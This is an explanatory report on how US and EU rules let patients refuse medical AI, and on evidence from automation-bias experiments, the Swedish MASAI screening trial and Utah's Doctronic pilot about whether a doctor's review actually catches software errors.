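The table compares the main rules. "No" in the fourth column means the rule itself gives no right to refuse, although a patient may have one under another law.

| Rule | Who must act | What the patient receives | Can the patient refuse the AI? | Role of a clinician's review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 3030 | Hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices | A disclaimer and a way to reach a person | No | Removes the duty to notify |
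| Texas SB 1188 | Practitioners who use AI for diagnosis | A disclosure | No | Required for records made with AI |
| Texas HB 149 | Health care providers | A notice by the first day of care | No | None |
| California AB 1979, from January 2027 | Hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices | No notice | No | Must remain possible; AI can't do licensed work alone |
| California SB 1120 | Health insurers | A professional's decision on medical necessity | No | Required |
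| Colorado and Maine therapy laws | Therapists | Written information and a request for consent | Yes, for recorded sessions | Required for treatment plans |
| All-party recording laws | Whoever records | A request for consent | Yes, the recording | None |
| 21st Century Cures Act | Software developers | Nothing directly | No | Must be possible for the software to be exempt |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Organisations that let machines decide | Human intervention and a chance to contest | Yes, if no exception applies | Takes most decisions outside the rule |
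| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Developers and users of high-risk AI | Notice and explanation for listed uses | No | Oversight required, but not of every case |

Patients have the clearest right to refuse AI when it records them, which is often the use least likely to harm them physically. They have almost no right to refuse AI that helps a doctor make a diagnosis, although it could affect their health much more. This is partly because legislators restricted secret recordings long before hospitals had AI scribes. It is also easier to turn off a recording than to find a radiologist who works without AI.

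Texas is the only state in the table that requires a general notice to patients when AI is used in diagnosis, and patients can do little with that notice except ask questions or go elsewhere. These laws offer little to Americans who want more say over their providers' use of AI.

Legislators have been more willing to protect the doctor's power to decide than the patient's, and some have accepted the doctor's judgment as a substitute for the patient's. AB 3030 doesn't require that a patient be told a message was AI-generated if a clinician has read it. Under the GDPR, a patient usually loses her right to object once a doctor has made a genuine decision. These rules are fair to patients only if the clinician is likely to notice when the software is wrong.

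## Does a doctor's review protect patients as they expect?

Many patients who want a doctor to have the final say expect the doctor to notice when the software is wrong. In experiments, doctors often miss these errors, and they sometimes overrule software that is right. But in a Swedish screening trial of more than 100,000 women, radiologists using AI found more cancers than those working without it, without raising more false alarms.

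### Doctors who see a wrong answer

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), the best-known test of automation bias in medicine, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and give each a category on the standard scale for breast findings. Each mammogram came with a category that the radiologists believed an AI had suggested. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

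| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists misjudged more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. But the figures don't apply directly to hospitals. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the AI was simulated. Its suggestions were wrong for 30% of the later images, and a hospital would be unlikely to keep software with that error rate. The table also compares wrong suggestions with right ones, so it doesn't show how the radiologists would have done without a suggestion.

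Experience gave more protection in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, an experiment in which nine doctors read 20 brain scans with and without AI. When the AI marked a harmless structure as an aneurysm, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without AI. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings with or without it. With so few readers, this is weak evidence that AI errors don't sway experts.

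Language models can mislead even doctors who know that the models make mistakes. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Its 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training, which included how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations, which about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Those physicians scored 73.3% on average and the others 84.9%, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the errors lowered scores only on the three cases where they were planted, the loss on those cases was about 28 points.

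Studies that plant errors in AI output measure how often doctors follow a wrong answer, but a patient's risk also depends on how often the AI gives one. In the trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the AI was wrong in only 120 of 5,264 observations. Seeing its output improved pathologists' accuracy more often than it reduced it. Accuracy fell in 32 observations (0.6%), and 12 of these met the researchers' strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong AI answer.

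In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated whether the share of tumour cells in a tissue sample was above or below 25%. In 560 assessments with AI, they changed their answer on its advice 67 times, 29 times from wrong to right and 38 times from right to wrong.

### What the final say adds and takes away

A doctor reviewing the software's answers can correct its mistakes but also reject answers that are right. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) published enough detail in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* to count how often each happened. In the study, 46 physicians in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They then saw a language model's answers, with links to guidelines, textbooks and case reports, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

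Rearranging the published counts shows what happened when the AI was right and when it was wrong:

| | AI right (644 decisions) | AI wrong (92 decisions) |
|---|---|---|
| Physician right before seeing the AI's answer | 473 | 48 |
| Physician right afterwards | 577 | 31 |

In the 92 decisions in which the AI was wrong, the physicians were right 48 times before seeing its answer but only 31 times after. In the 644 decisions in which the AI was right, they ended up wrong 67 times. Overall, the physicians were right in 70.8% of decisions alone and 82.6% with the AI's help, while the AI alone was right in 87.5%. The AI's help clearly made the physicians more accurate, but their review did not give patients a safer AI, because they introduced more errors than they corrected.

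The 87.5% may be inflated because the questions came from public test sets, which the model may have seen in training. Its lead over the physicians could be smaller on new patients.

Two earlier trials used written cases that weren't public. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 physicians to use either GPT-4 plus ordinary reference sources or those sources alone. GPT-4 by itself scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it, but physicians who used it scored only 2 points higher than those who didn't, a difference that could be due to chance.

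Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, suspected that the physicians hadn't known how to use the model effectively. They built a version of GPT-4 that assessed each case, compared its assessment with the clinician's and pointed out where the two differed. The 70 clinicians in their study did much better with it.

| Study | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
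|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, 50 physicians | 74% | 76% | 16 points above doctors without AI |
| Everett and colleagues, 70 clinicians | 75% | 82% or 85%, depending on who went first | 87% or 90% |
| Chanda and colleagues, 46 physicians | 70.8% | 82.6% | 87.5% |

(Everett and colleagues give 90% for the AI alone in their abstract and 87% in their results. It rests on only 30 responses, and neither figure differs significantly from the scores of clinicians with AI.)

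The software can help doctors a great deal in subjects they know less well. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, 42 orthopaedic physicians diagnosed the same 40 cases before and after seeing a model's suggestions. Accuracy rose from 42% to 69% among mid-level physicians and from 59% to 83% among senior ones. Some of that gain could come from looking at each case twice, but probably not all of it.

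Adding a doctor did not clearly improve on the AI alone in any of the three studies in the table. However, all three used written questions or cases, which favours software because somebody has already examined the patient, decided which facts matter and typed them out. A doctor in a clinic may notice that a patient is breathless or has misunderstood a question, but the doctors in these studies had no chance to do so.

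### The Swedish screening trial

The MASAI trial tested AI on real patients in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results for 105,934 women randomly assigned to this standard method or to screening with AI between April 2021 and December 2022. The AI marked suspicious areas for the radiologists and gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two of them read it.

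The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening or within two years. This rate is a good measure of safety because interval cancers include those that screening missed.

| Result | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening found (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
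| Share of healthy women correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The researchers had decided in advance that AI-supported screening would pass if its rate of interval cancers was no more than 20% higher than the rate without AI. It passed, with a ratio of 0.88 and a 95% interval from 0.65 to 1.18. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reported "fewer missed cancer cases", which slightly overstates the result. There were 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.41). The gain in sensitivity is better supported (p = 0.031). Earlier reports from the trial found that screening with AI detected 29% more cancers and reduced radiologists' reading work by 44%.

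This is much better evidence about patients' safety than any experiment with planted errors, because it shows what happened to women in a working screening programme. Automation bias may well have misled some of the radiologists, but if it did, the cancers they found with the AI's help made up for it.

MASAI doesn't show that the radiologists' review kept the women safe. The trial had no group in which AI read the mammograms alone, so nobody can tell how many of its errors the radiologists corrected. With AI-supported screening, many women had their images reviewed by one radiologist instead of two, and the results were no worse. The trial also tested only one way of dividing the work, in one country's screening programme, so a hospital that installs a different tool and tells its radiologists to monitor it can't claim the same results.

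### What a useful review needs

A radiologist with a long list of scans to read can't compare everything the AI flags with last year's scan. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, time pressure didn't make the experts follow wrong advice more often, but their errors were larger when they did. Using AI well can also take extra time. The review *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* describes a trial in which GPT-4 raised 92 physicians' scores on treatment decisions by 6.5 points but added about two minutes to each case. A hospital that buys AI to save time may therefore leave doctors too little time to check its advice properly.

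Better software won't necessarily solve this. AHRQ, the US agency for research on health care quality, warns that clinicians may become less vigilant when a tool rarely makes mistakes, and then miss the few it does make.

The doctor also needs information that doesn't come from the software. Chanda and colleagues' physicians had links to sources for this purpose, but the links could mislead them too. When a physician had been right and the AI was wrong, the physician kept the right answer in 23 of 25 decisions if none of the sources seemed to support the AI. If one did seem to support it, the physician kept the right answer in only 8 of 23. (The researchers didn't vary the sources at random, so part of the difference may arise because a doctor who already finds an answer convincing reads its sources more kindly.)

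Everett and colleagues compared clinicians who gave their own view before seeing the AI's with clinicians who saw the AI's first. Overall scores did not differ significantly, but those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. When the clinician went first, the AI's opinion wasn't fully independent. The researchers had told it to analyse the case before considering the clinician's answers, but the transcripts suggest that those answers often influenced its analysis anyway. A patient whose doctor uses AI in this way may therefore get a less independent second opinion than she expects.

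A check that comes from neither the doctor nor the AI looks more promising. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians saw ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations for six cases, three of them with planted errors. Half also saw the model's accuracy on standard tests and a traffic-light signal for each case, based on ratings by three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other half (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). The signal would help much less when all the models make the same error.

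General knowledge of AI's faults did not make the physicians in Pakistan safe, although the trial had no untrained group and so can't show whether the training helped a little. A radiologist needs more specific knowledge, for example that this program often misses nodules in scarred lungs. Explanations don't reliably supply such knowledge. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports that Jabbour and colleagues found that systematically biased AI still made clinicians less accurate when it came with visual explanations. A partly correct explanation can even make things worse. The law professor Nicholson Price, in *Comment on Chapters 1 and 4* (2024), summarises research by Lakkaraju and Farronato in which physicians with plenty of accurate information about a model's recommendations did better than the model alone. Physicians with only a little accurate information did worse than the model, as did those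 with plenty of information that was only somewhat accurate.

Lastly, a doctor has to be able to disagree with the AI without taking on too much extra work or legal risk. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) describes a specialist who sees a harmless cyst on a thyroid scan that the AI flags as probably cancer. If she accepts the flag, the patient may have a needless biopsy. If she overrules it, she has to document her reasons and reassure the patient, and she may be liable for a late diagnosis if the AI turns out to be right. Many doctors in her position would order the biopsy, and the record would still show that a doctor had reviewed the result.

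### Whether doctors lose the skill they need

A doctor who relies on AI for years may become worse at spotting its mistakes. The main evidence is a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues on colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. Four Polish centres introduced AI that points out adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Scimex reports that the researchers looked only at examinations done without AI, 795 before the change and 648 after it. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the earlier examinations and 22.4% of the later ones.

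The 6-point drop has a 95% interval from 1.6 to 10.5, according to HMP Global Learning Network, and it remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. But this was a before-and-after comparison of different patients over a few months, and something other than AI may have changed at the centres. There is also evidence against a loss of skill. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on a study by Okumura and colleagues, describes the results in its title as "a reassuring signal" for AI-assisted colonoscopy. It is still unclear whether AI usually erodes doctors' skill or builds it. If it does erode skill, a review that works in the first year could gradually become less useful without anyone noticing.

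### Price's warning

Price, who helped run the American rash experiment, doubts that clinicians can do what many of its respondents seemed to hope. In *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (2025), he argues that physicians and other providers are poorly prepared to make sure that AI is safe for each patient. He told the University of Michigan Law School that clinicians "often aren't great at catching AI errors", citing lack of time, automation bias and lack of training. He calls putting a human in the loop, meaning that a person takes part in each decision, a "deeply ingrained and easy solution" that is not a good one in many situations.

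Part of his warning is that AI could be most valuable where there is no specialist, but patients there gain nothing if the rules require a specialist to check every result. In his 2024 comment, he adds that designers and regulators tend to imagine a well-trained physician with plenty of time, and that a system designed for that physician can fail when someone else uses it.

Price wants to keep doctors involved, but he wants hospitals to decide what the doctor is there to do, since explaining a result kindly and double-checking it are different jobs. He wants hospitals to then give doctors the means to do that job, and someone to monitor how well the doctor and the AI perform together over time. MASAI fits this advice quite well, because the researchers decided in advance how the radiologists and the software would share the work and then measured the result.

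Abulibdeh (2026), in *Who's really in the loop?*, calls human oversight of medical AI more "symbolic reassurance" than real protection and wants to move liability from clinicians to the organisations that design and use the tools. That description is too sweeping to cover every kind of review, because doctors in the experiments corrected some errors, but it does fit reviews in which a doctor signs dozens of results in a few minutes.

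### When no doctor looks at the result

Some AI systems make a diagnosis without a doctor's review. Price gives the example of IDx-DR, which diagnoses diabetic retinopathy, damage to the back of the eye that can lead to blindness. It is meant to give patients a diagnosis that used to require an ophthalmologist, so requiring a doctor's review would defeat its purpose. A patient who might otherwise wait months for a specialist, or never see one, has good reason to accept the system's diagnosis. In Texas, the notice rule for diagnosis would require that she be told about the AI, but California's notice law would not apply.

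Seven months after Utah's Doctronic pilot launched, it was still in its first phase, with a physician authorising every renewal, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, although the pilot is often described as prescribing without a doctor. The AI can renew prescriptions for about 190 drugs, including psychiatric drugs and birth control.

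Results from the first five months give some idea of what the physicians add. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first physician wanted more information, a second reviewed the case. At least one physician found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases, which leaves about 3% that neither approved. Once physicians check only a sample, most renewals of this kind would go to the pharmacy without anyone asking for more information. Physicians also thought that 31% of the cases the AI refused to renew could have gone ahead, and the company says it can adjust the system to approve more.

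These figures come from Doctronic's own physicians, who judged the cases on the information the AI had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention a new diagnosis, both the AI and the physician might miss it. In a *Policy Memorandum* (2026), Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy examined whether to require access to the patient's health record, which would give both an independent source. About three months into the pilot, the office had received no reports of serious safety incidents.

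Patients in the pilot can easily tell that the service is unusual. According to Healthesystems' *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Pilot* (2026), they go to Doctronic's website, enter the drug, upload an identity document and a selfie, and pay $4. They will find it harder to learn what the doctor does. The state's announcement of the pilot called the AI "autonomous", while its information page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, says that it works "with physician oversight". That phrase applies equally to the first phase and to the later spot checks, which Fierce Healthcare reports will begin in the second phase and cover only 10% of cases.

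### What a promise of review tells a patient

Many patients accept AI because a doctor will check its output. A hospital's statement about that check is therefore part of what they agree to, and it can mislead them even if it is true.

| What the patient hears | What she may assume | What may happen |
|---|---|---|
| "A doctor reviews every result" | The doctor will catch the software's mistakes | The doctor sees the software's answer first and usually accepts it |
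| "Physicians oversee the AI" | A doctor approves my prescription before I take it | A doctor checks a sample of prescriptions each month |
| "Your doctor makes the final decision" | She will overrule the software if she disagrees | Overruling it costs her time and could expose her to a lawsuit |

Suppose the patient with the nodule asks whether she should worry about software reading her scan. The clinic answers that a radiologist reviews every result, and she stops asking. If the radiologist spends only a few seconds approving each of the software's flags, her worry was justified, and the clinic's answer has left her less cautious than no answer would have. The radiologist's signature still has some value to her if she mainly wants someone to be accountable for the result, but the clinic doesn't know whether that is what she wanted.

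To correct patients' expectations, it is more useful to tell them how the doctor and the software perform together than to warn every patient that doctors miss AI's errors. Such a warning would lead some to refuse a combination that is better than ordinary care. A Swedish clinic that used the MASAI method could tell women that software helps decide whether one or two radiologists read their mammograms, and that in a large trial this found more cancers without more false alarms. Women would then know that a second radiologist may not look at their images, and why the clinic thinks this is safe. Lund University notes that the examination felt no different to the women in the trial, so they would not have discovered the change on their own.

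Most hospitals have no such trial of their own tools. They can still tell patients whether a doctor reviews the result before or after it takes effect, and whether the doctor examines the scan itself or only the software's report. If no doctor reviews the result, hospitals should say so. They shouldn't present a doctor's review as proof of safety until they have measured how often doctors correct the software's errors and how often they change a correct result to a wrong one.
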